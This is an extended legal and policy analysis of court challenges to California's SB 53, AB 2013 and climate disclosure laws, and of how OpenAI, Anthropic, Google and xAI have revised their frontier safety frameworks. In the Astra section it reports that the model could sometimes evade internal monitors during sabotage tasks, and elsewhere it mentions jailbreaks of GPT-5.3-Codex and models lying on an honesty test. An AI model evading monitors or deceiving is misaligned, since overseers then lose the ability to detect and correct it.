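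The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that the laws compelled companies to "speak the State's preferred views on climate change" (motion summarised in Climate Litigation Database, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*). In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to SB 253, reasoning that emissions are facts and that the law didn't make companies "agree or even comment on" climate policy, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reported. He applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261.

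The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on 9 November 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The panel left the Scope 1 and 2 disclosure requirements in force but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment.

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority considered Scope 1 and 2 reports commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions". High emissions may warn investors of lower returns, much as a label warns a shopper about a product. The majority also reasoned that a company reporting 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide doesn't have to admit wrongdoing or support the state's climate policy.

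The panel applied intermediate scrutiny to these reports and left open whether *Zauderer* could apply. It accepted that California had substantial interests in informing investors and in reducing emissions. For the interest in reducing emissions, it relied on studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8% when companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2. The panel rejected the business groups' arguments that the state could have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself.

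The Scope 3 requirement failed because the figures depend on what other people do. A carmaker would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or fall back on industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. The panel also thought Scope 3 emissions affected a company's own finances too remotely to matter much to investors. It therefore treated these reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

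SB 261 is the closer match to SB 53, because it requires a company to assess a risk and describe its response. The panel objected that the assessment requires predictions about matters such as future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. The company must then say how climate change should affect its business model and strategy, which is a value judgement, and it must do all this within a framework the state prescribes. A farming company can look up how much diesel it burned last year, but it has to guess whether a future legislature will tax fertiliser, and its guess may reveal something about its politics.

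The panel held that SB 261 probably fails strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options. The state could encourage companies to disclose their risks voluntarily. If it wanted lower emissions, it could regulate emissions directly.

A developer could make both points against SB 53, so *Sanchez* strengthens the argument that a standard written by the state may restrict speech less than a duty to publish a framework. California would have two answers that it lacked in the climate case. The legislature found that voluntary reporting on AI risk had been inconsistent. The state also doesn't yet know enough to write good safety tests, whereas it has regulated emissions for decades.

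The ruling is preliminary, since the panel decided only which claims were likely to succeed. The trial court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the Scope 3 disclosure requirements. If it can't, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 requirements as well. WilmerHale thought further review was likely because the panel was divided.

### Why the state's argument about deception failed

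California also defended the climate laws as a way to prevent misleading speech, arguing that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible or publicising climate commitments. According to Morrison Foerster, the panel held that the record did not support this interest. The state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people, and some of its examples, such as a company with green branding lobbying against climate legislation, were not inherently misleading.

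This matters for SB 53 because even xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* allows the lenient test when a disclosure corrects deception. California would have a better claim to that test if it could show that AI developers routinely mislead the public about safety, but it would need fairly broad evidence. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 while publishing its own safety framework, which isn't inherently misleading by the panel's reasoning. The legislature's finding that developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient doesn't show that they were dishonest either.

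California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges deceptive safety statements, so it could eventually produce some of the missing evidence. But even a win would concern only one company, and proven cases against several would put the state in a stronger position. The state has less need for such a record with the false-statement ban, which punishes misleading statements directly.

### The training-data ruling

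AB 2013 requires developers of any size that offer generative AI systems to Californians, even for free, to publish a summary of each system's training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including who supplied or owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Nearly all of this information is about the past, and a developer can look it up or estimate it.

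xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first disclosures were due. When Judge Bernal refused the company a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, he took strict scrutiny as his starting point but decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare the AI models on the market, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

xAI had argued that the law was really about bias in AI, which is a politically charged subject, and cited a legislative analysis of the bill. Bernal answered that the passage about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the statute requires a developer to discuss bias. California could not give this answer for SB 53, because the subject a developer might call political, catastrophic risk, is in the text of nearly every duty.

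Bernal suggested that he might find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But he did not apply *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising and AB 2013 seemed too far from that setting. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and said it was too early to tell whether the law required more information than necessary.

xAI lost largely because it had not yet proved enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported. A distinct possibility is less than the likelihood of success that an injunction requires, so the two remarks are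 consistent. California won the motion without establishing that AB 2013 is constitutional.

*Sanchez* and Bernal's order both applied intermediate scrutiny to factual disclosures, so California can't count on the *Zauderer* test even for the plainest facts in a framework. It will probably have to present evidence that the disclosure does some good.

### xAI's appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court.

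xAI wants strict scrutiny. California describes the summaries as factual product disclosures and wants a less demanding test. It has support from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, whose brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech and that *Zauderer* applies. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also filed a brief. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the large technology companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions.

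At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If the state can demand anything a customer might like to know, the First Amendment gives companies very little protection. California could draw a limit from *Sanchez*, under which a business may have to report facts about its own operations when they bear on a transaction. Training data seems to fall within that limit, but much of a safety framework fits less clearly.

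A published decision by one Ninth Circuit panel normally binds later panels, so the judges in xAI's case will probably have to follow *Sanchez* unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court changes it. This makes it harder for xAI to win a ruling that every compelled disclosure about AI faces strict scrutiny.

The experts in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July, feared such a ruling. They thought a broad win for xAI could put SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at risk. Ben Rashkovich of LASST expected the courts to favour California. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, the advocacy group that wants a stronger law than SB 53, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences of a win would be severe. Since *Sanchez*, the danger to framework laws no longer depends on xAI winning, because a developer can rely on the decision against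 SB 261 even if the court upholds AB 2013.

xAI's property claim is less of a threat to framework laws. The company argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted AB 2013 summaries without apparent difficulty, and describes OpenAI's as particularly general.

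### SB 53, duty by duty

No court has applied either ruling to SB 53, so this section is analysis. It builds on the advice Sokhansanj and Arnold gave legislators in June, before *Sanchez*, to ask companies for facts instead of judgements. In the table, "risk" means the chance that a court would block the duty on First Amendment grounds.

| What the developer must report | Argument that it reports a fact or existing policy | Argument that it compels a forecast | Risk |
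|---|---|---|---|
| Release facts | The release date and intended uses describe a product on the market | Very weak | Low |
| Use of outside evaluators | Either the company hired a laboratory or it didn't | Weak, unless the company must say whether the checks were good enough | Low |
| Risk thresholds | A threshold is an internal rule, under which a given test result triggers given safeguards | Setting one means predicting which abilities could lead to mass killing | Moderate |
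| Mitigations | The filters and access controls already exist | Calling them adequate means predicting what attackers will do | Moderate |
| Summaries of risk assessments | The company reports tests it has already run | The conclusion estimates the chance of an event that has never happened | High |
| Confidential filings with the state | Incident reports describe past events | Summaries of risk from internal use estimate future danger | Low for incidents, fairly high for risk summaries |

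The release facts are close to what AB 2013 requires, and Bernal's reasoning about comparing products fits them well. Whether outside evaluators were involved is also a matter of record. In the earlier example of the untested filter, a report that the laboratory spent 40 hours on it would be as factual as an emissions figure. It would also be embarrassing, but as Wright pointed out in the climate case, a factual disclosure doesn't become controversial just because some readers will think worse of the company.

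Thresholds are harder to classify. GPT-5.3-Codex's test scores, and OpenAI's decision to treat the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, are facts about past events. But OpenAI's definition of "High" is partly a prediction about what attackers could achieve with such a model. California would say it is only asking for a rule the company already uses. That is a good answer in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had such a rule before SB 53, but it is weaker for a developer that had never set a threshold and would have to make the prediction to publish one.

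*Sanchez* suggests that a requirement to disclose mitigations may not survive a compelled-speech challenge just because mitigations are things a company has actually done. SB 261 also required companies to report the measures they had adopted, and the panel still held the whole law likely unconstitutional. Among SB 53's mitigation disclosures, the easiest to defend is probably the description of how a developer secures its model weights. Theft is an ordinary business risk, and the weights may be the company's most valuable asset, so investors have reason to care about their security. A description of the filter on biological questions is probably harder to defend, because the filter protects strangers, most of whom will never deal with the company.

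A developer could also compare its framework to a Scope 3 report, since many of the catastrophes SB 53 covers would result from other people's use of a model. California would have a fairly strong reply. Scope 3 reports failed partly because the information belonged to suppliers and customers, and the reporting company could only collect or estimate it. The case for SB 53 assumes that the developer runs the tests and knows more about the results than anyone outside. That argument is stronger for test results than for a prediction about how often criminals will misuse the model.

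The duty to summarise risk assessments is the one most like SB 261's. Suppose the company with the filter writes that an outside laboratory found two ways past it in 200 hours, and then that "we judge the remaining risk of catastrophe acceptable". The first statement looks like a Scope 1 report. The second combines a forecast with a value judgement, because it depends on the probability of an attack and on how much danger the company thinks the public should bear. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments and their results, and a developer could argue that nobody can summarise a risk assessment without giving its conclusion.

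Even the factual half is less standardized than emissions figures. Companies have common units and accounting methods for greenhouse gases, but the result of a safety test depends heavily on who runs it. For example, the outside teams that attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards needed very different amounts of time for each jailbreak they found, and an investor or a customer couldn't judge how safe the model is from either team's figure. A court could accept that test results are facts and still doubt that publishing them directly advances the state's interest.

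Keeping the filings confidential helps the state's case less than one might expect. A private filing doesn't make a company tell its customers that its product is dangerous, so it intrudes less on the company's public message. But because investors and customers never see the filing, it is hard to call it commercial speech on the reasoning in *Sanchez*. California would have to defend the filings as a tool the government needs for emergency planning. That defence is strong for a report of an incident that has injured someone and weaker for a quarterly estimate of what might go wrong.

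### The evidence California would need

The factual duties can get intermediate scrutiny only if California connects them to a commercial transaction. Bernal relied on customers comparing products, and the panel in *Sanchez* relied on investors. SB 53's transparency reports come out when a developer deploys a model, so they can plausibly inform customers. The investor argument may be better for the framework itself. A developer whose model contributed to a deadly attack could face ruinous lawsuits, and an investor might want to know how carefully the developer tests for that danger. This reasoning would probably apply to privately owned developers too, since the panel refused to confine SB 253 to public companies.

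But the panel rejected Scope 3 partly because its effect on a company's finances was too remote, and a catastrophe that may never happen could seem remote too. The climate record also contained studies of what reporting achieved. California has no known equivalent of the 7% to 8% reduction for safety frameworks, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a reduction in them. The state could try to measure something easier to observe, such as whether developers test more thoroughly or fix more weaknesses once they must publish.

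*Sanchez* doesn't address the compliance duty, because neither climate law requires a company to carry out the plans it reports. That duty gives California an argument it couldn't make for SB 261. Because a developer must follow its framework, publishing it lets the public see what the law requires of that company. A court might find this more convincing than a general interest in corporate opinions about risk. But the developer would reply that the state is attaching a penalty to a forecast it had no right to demand.

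If California lost on some of the duties, a judge would have to separate them from the rest. SB 253 puts Scope 3 emissions in their own provision, but in SB 53 a single required topic can call for both facts and forecasts. A court could stop the state from penalising a developer for omitting its opinion of the remaining risk, while still letting the state demand a description of the tests. Developers would still have to publish most of the framework, but it might not include their own conclusion about the risk.

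### Whether AI catastrophe is as contested as climate policy

*Sanchez* makes this question less important. The court allowed Scope 1 reports and blocked climate-risk reports, though both concern one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. A developer therefore can't defeat every duty in SB 53 just by showing that people disagree about AI catastrophe. Whether the subject is political matters most where a framework calls for opinions or the state seeks *Zauderer* review.

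In some ways, the politics of AI catastrophe seem less settled into two camps. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a writer at a conservative think tank supports mandatory transparency. Trump's order against state AI laws fits a two-camp split better. These examples don't measure public opinion, and people can oppose a law while agreeing about the danger it addresses.

The scientific dispute, however, is probably wider for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists agree that emissions warm the planet and mostly argue about how much, how fast and what to do, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a model could escape human control at all. Scientific disagreement was enough to rule out the lenient *Zauderer* test in the acrylamide and glyphosate cases, so a developer could keep the state from using that test even if a court rejected the argument that AI catastrophe is as political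 as climate policy.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that the cases follow a pattern, though not a formal rule. Judges seem more wary of disclosures that imply a product is harmful or undercut the company's own message than of those that explain how the product works. This pattern counts against SB 53's references to catastrophe, because a framework implies that the developer's product might help kill more than 50 people. It is less of a problem when the law is applied to Anthropic, which supported the bill and had already published such warnings, than when it is applied to a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary.

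### Who has challenged the framework laws

It is unconfirmed whether anyone has challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The known suits by xAI, the most active challenger, concern other kinds of law. In July, Transformer's experts described the threat to the three framework laws as indirect, through the AB 2013 appeal. Their description is weak evidence that no direct challenge was under way then.

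The Justice Department has taken part in at least two of xAI's cases. It intervened in the company's suit against Colorado's AI Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department filed in August in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. These filings show that the department is willing to act on Trump's order, but not that its AI litigation task force has chosen a framework law as a target.

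The Minnesota case also shows that waiting to sue can hurt a developer's chances of getting a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued in late July, almost three months after the governor signed the ban and only days before it took effect. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because the company had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

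A developer that now asked for a similar order against SB 53 would have to explain why it had complied since January 2026. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, but Governor Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, so a company suing in December would have waited more than eight months. A judge in New York wouldn't have to follow the Minnesota decision. A developer facing a penalty could also raise the First Amendment as a defence, however long it had waited.

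Federal courts in New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so *Sanchez* doesn't bind them. Developers can use nearly the same framework in those states as in California. If a California court blocked a demand for a risk assessment, a New York court could still uphold a demand for the same assessment, and the developer would have to publish it.

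## How far developers can revise or weaken their own standard

SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This mostly addresses the trade groups' worry that a company would be stuck with an outdated safeguard, but it also largely confirms ARI's complaint that a company can discard an inconvenient promise. The companies' own record is more mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each put their legal commitments in one document and their more ambitious promises in another, but OpenAI also tightened much of its practice in 2026.

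### What the law requires of a change

The text published by the California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is enough. The 30-day rule applies when the developer makes a "material modification", which the statute doesn't define. Cutting 200 hours of outside testing to 20 is surely material. Replacing "200 hours" with "a rigorous programme" probably is too, but the company is the first to decide and could call it a clarification. The statute also doesn't say what a justification has to contain, so "our competitors do less" would qualify.

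A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required amendment, but the penalty clause doesn't mention the yearly review. A developer that skips the review is clearly exposed to a fine only if it promised the review in its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to an assessment at least every 12 months.

Companies can also bind themselves to a procedure for changing their frameworks. One of the ten required subjects is how the developer revisits and updates its framework, and the developer must follow whatever procedure it describes. A company that promised to get its board's approval before removing a safeguard would break the law by skipping the board. OpenAI promised only to present material updates to a board committee "for oversight" and to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, which adds little to what the statute already requires.

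California's SB 53 doesn't require the state to approve a change to a developer's framework, or the developer to give notice of one. The legislature's findings say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law doesn't require them to take it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the California law nor the New York one sets a minimum standard for a developer's framework. The Illinois law, which uses California's wording, doesn't set one either. Illinois's auditors could catch a company breaking its own rules, but the company would often have changed those rules before the auditors arrived.

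### Which version binds a release

Suppose the company with the untested filter decides to change its rule instead of breaking it. On 1 March its website still carries the promise not to release a model above its biological-weapons threshold until outside experts have tested the filter. On 2 March its executives replace this with a promise to test the filter "internally or externally, as appropriate". On 5 March the company releases the model after internal tests only. It publishes the amended framework, with a justification, on 1 April.

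The publication is on time because 1 April is 30 days after the change. The statute doesn't specify which version was "its own frontier AI framework" on 5 March, so it is unclear whether the company broke its framework that day.

The company would point out that the statute defines a framework as "documented" protocols and doesn't mention publication. The legislature also allowed 30 days to publish, so it must have expected some changes to take effect before publication. If the old text still applied during those days, a developer that switched to a better filter would be in breach until it updated its website.

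The state would reply that the statute requires a developer to comply with a framework and publish it, so the framework it follows must be the published one. If a company could follow an unpublished text, outsiders could not tell whether it was complying. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which helps the state answer the argument that penalty provisions should be read narrowly. The state's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the 30-day rule makes it uncertain whether a court would adopt it.

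The company would have another problem on 5 March, because its transparency report for the release must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework. Describing the new rule would reveal the change, but claiming to have followed the framework while only the old promise is online would probably be misleading. A company could more easily hide an amendment that affected only the internal use of a model, because internal use requires no public release report and the risk summaries sent to the state are confidential.

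If the executives had changed the rule on 9 March, after the release, the company would have been in breach, and nothing in SB 53 allows a later amendment to cure the breach. But the Attorney General would need minutes or emails to prove when the change was made. The Act's requirement to keep unredacted text for five years does not expressly cover superseded versions or records of when a developer adopted them.

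A well-advised company would avoid this by publishing the weaker rule just before releasing the model, on the same day. The uncertainty about the 30 days therefore matters less than it appears, because the law lets a company reach the same result openly.

### Five routes to a weaker standard

Amending the text is only one way to weaken a promise. The table applies five routes to the promise of an outside test.

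| Route | What the company does | Does the 30-day rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Open amendment | Deletes the promise | Yes |
| Softer wording | Changes "will" to "may, where appropriate" | Yes, if the change is material |
| Built-in discretion | Uses a power, already in the text, to waive the test | No, because the text stays the same |
| Reinterpretation | Explains in a report on a new model that the promise never covered models of this kind | Probably not, if this is a fair reading |
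| Separate compliance document | Keeps the promise in a voluntary policy and leaves it out of the legal framework | Only if the promise was in the legal framework before |

When a developer openly amends its framework, the public can at least see what was removed. A developer that instead relies on discretion or reinterpretation avoids the 30-day rule altogether, and outsiders may notice only if they compare a model report closely with the framework. OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, reinterpreted a clause without changing its wording. A developer with a separate compliance document can keep its most impressive promises on its website without giving the Attorney General a way to enforce them directly.

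### What holds a developer back

The ten required subjects prevent a developer from dropping a topic entirely, but not from doing little about it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the categories it tracked most closely and into a list of research topics. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both kinds of weapon, so a framework that ignored them would be open to challenge. OpenAI's 2026 governance document covers them by name, but its more serious risk tiers describe only biological and chemical abilities, and for nuclear risks OpenAI promises further research.

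The ban on false statements strengthens the justification requirement. If a company writes that it dropped outside tests because its internal ones are better, but its employees discussed only the launch date in their emails, the Attorney General could sue over the explanation even though the amendment was lawful. A company that truthfully said the tests cost too much would not face that claim, though it could still be criticized.

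The ban also covers what a company says about its voluntary policies. A company can stop following one of these policies without breaking SB 53, but it can't claim to still be following it.

Whistleblowers have less protection when they report a lawful change than when they report a breach. An employee who reports a breach needs reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the Act, while one who reports a lawful weakening needs reasonable cause to believe that there is "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which is a harder test to meet. The Act's internal reporting channel may help more. A large developer must let covered employees raise such concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates. Because it must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, unless a report accuses one of them, directors would at least find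 it difficult to say later that nobody objected.

Concern for reputation can discourage a developer from weakening its framework only if someone compares the versions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings, particularly when hiring or relations with regulators are at stake. They also warn that without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. SB 53's publication rule should help, at least for the document it covers.

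### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, almost three months before SB 53 contained a framework duty. In that version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. It said this risk needed society-wide solutions and did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. It said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations.

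The new version also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is a smaller retreat than it sounds, because the first version scored models *after* safeguards, so it too allowed the release of a highly capable model once safeguards had lowered its score. The test for release changed more. It had required a score of "medium" or below, and now requires a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

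Some changes made the framework stricter or clearer. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category, required written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and addressed the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the revision as introducing stronger requirements for minimising risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the structure more sensible but found that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. Both descriptions can be right, since a better-organised framework can still give OpenAI more freedom.

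The most criticised addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show this. OpenAI's reason was that a reckless release by another developer raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

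These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match rivals. But if every careful developer had such a clause, the least careful developer could set the level for all of them, with the rest staying just above it. OpenAI could also lower its safeguards under the clause without changing the text, so in a framework governed by SB 53, the 30-day rule might never apply. The promise of public acknowledgement has no deadline.

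A less noticed provision could have a similar effect. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's dangerous release could therefore make a modest safeguard look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge anything.

### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's firmest rule was for models with Critical capability. The company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for such a model. In cybersecurity, one way to reach this level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

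That rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the large run restarted on 28 August. In that post, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

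OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. It had to halt development only until it had specified adequate standards, and in August it set out stricter isolation, monitoring and protection for model weights. Another part of the 2025 framework requires safeguards *during* the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI evidently expected such development to be possible.

The argument against OpenAI is that it promised to halt development, not just the parts that fell short of new controls. On 7 August it was still putting those controls in place. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and had only failed to rule that out. That reply is weak, because in its governance document OpenAI describes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model is. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but it makes the rule much less demanding than most people would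 have thought in 2025.

Describing the episode only as weakening would be unfair, because OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delays. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Without the framework, the company might have slowed down less or told the public later.

The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to check, and an outsider who disagreed with it would struggle to prove it wrong. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with the release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The 2025 framework suggests that if a Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI should show that they hold up against that ability. OpenAI answered that the evasion came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade the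 monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

By then the framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It had therefore released its first Critical model while the detailed rules for such models were mostly in blog posts. If OpenAI later dropped a rule that existed only in a post, it would have no modified framework to publish, though it still couldn't claim to be following the rule.

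### One document for the law and another for the larger promises

Even if OpenAI did break its promise to halt, California might not be able to penalise it. On 28 May 2026, about three months after the Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

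The table compares the two.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest catastrophe covered | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Top level for cyberattacks | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in almost the same words |
| Consequence of reaching it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | No halt rule; no deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |
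| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Required at the High cyber level | No matching clause |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Manipulation | Dropped | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Adjustment to competitors | Allowed on conditions | No such clause |

The governance document adds to the original as well as cutting from it. It covers smaller disasters, brings manipulation back and leaves out the competitor clause. In it, OpenAI also firmly promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The document omits the two clauses that caused OpenAI the most difficulty in 2026: the promise to halt and the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Without the second clause, a watchdog that brought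 the same complaint about a new model would need a different legal basis.

The Attorney General could argue that the older document, the Preparedness Framework, is also binding. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases. That might make the appendix binding, but probably not the rest, given how clearly OpenAI identified the newer document as its legal framework.

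The state might do better to examine how OpenAI made the change. In February, OpenAI did not dispute that it was bound by its Preparedness Framework. If that document was its SB 53 framework until May, replacing it with one that lacks the promise to halt looks like a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to give the public a justification. In its announcement, OpenAI explained the new document's purpose but did not mention what it leaves out. A court would have to decide whether a general explanation justifies every change.

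In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law, covering weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy setting out what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

Anthropic then rewrote its voluntary policy. Since 2023, it had promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what others do. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would do little good if less careful rivals carried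 on. It also said that dangerous capability had proved hard to measure against clear thresholds and that governments had moved slowly.

The additions have some value. Delaney and colleagues drew many of their recommendations for reporting on internal models from risk reports that companies such as Anthropic had already published. But the old promise would have obliged Anthropic to stop, not just to inform the public of a danger. SB 53 probably did not require the company to justify removing the promise, because it was in the voluntary policy, but Anthropic gave its reasons anyway.

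### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's changes have mostly been additions. In September 2025, the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. Google presented these changes as keeping up with new evidence about risk. However, Delaney and colleagues describe the framework's measures for high-stakes internal use as "illustrative", which falls well short of a promise. In the February 2025 version, Google had also warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, without the conditions that OpenAI attached to its own competitor clause.

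xAI's framework of August 2025 shows that a precise rule can still be a weak one. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. An Attorney General could enforce that easily, but a model could pass while lying in 49% of cases.

Companies also borrow from each other's frameworks. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI said that Meta's framework had helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its new capability and safeguards reports paralleled Anthropic's. Such borrowing could spread loopholes as well as good practices.

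### How the frameworks scored before enforcement began

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 developers. They took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in total, and accompanied each score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

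Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practices would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would have earned 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

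These scores don't measure compliance with SB 53, which requires neither an internal audit nor most of the other practices. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so it is a hard standard for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, that scoring involves judgement, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down.

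Stelling and colleagues' findings on wording are more useful for judging enforcement. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole group weaken its standards together. Some commitments had also become weaker over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account, which is how an Attorney General would have to use them.

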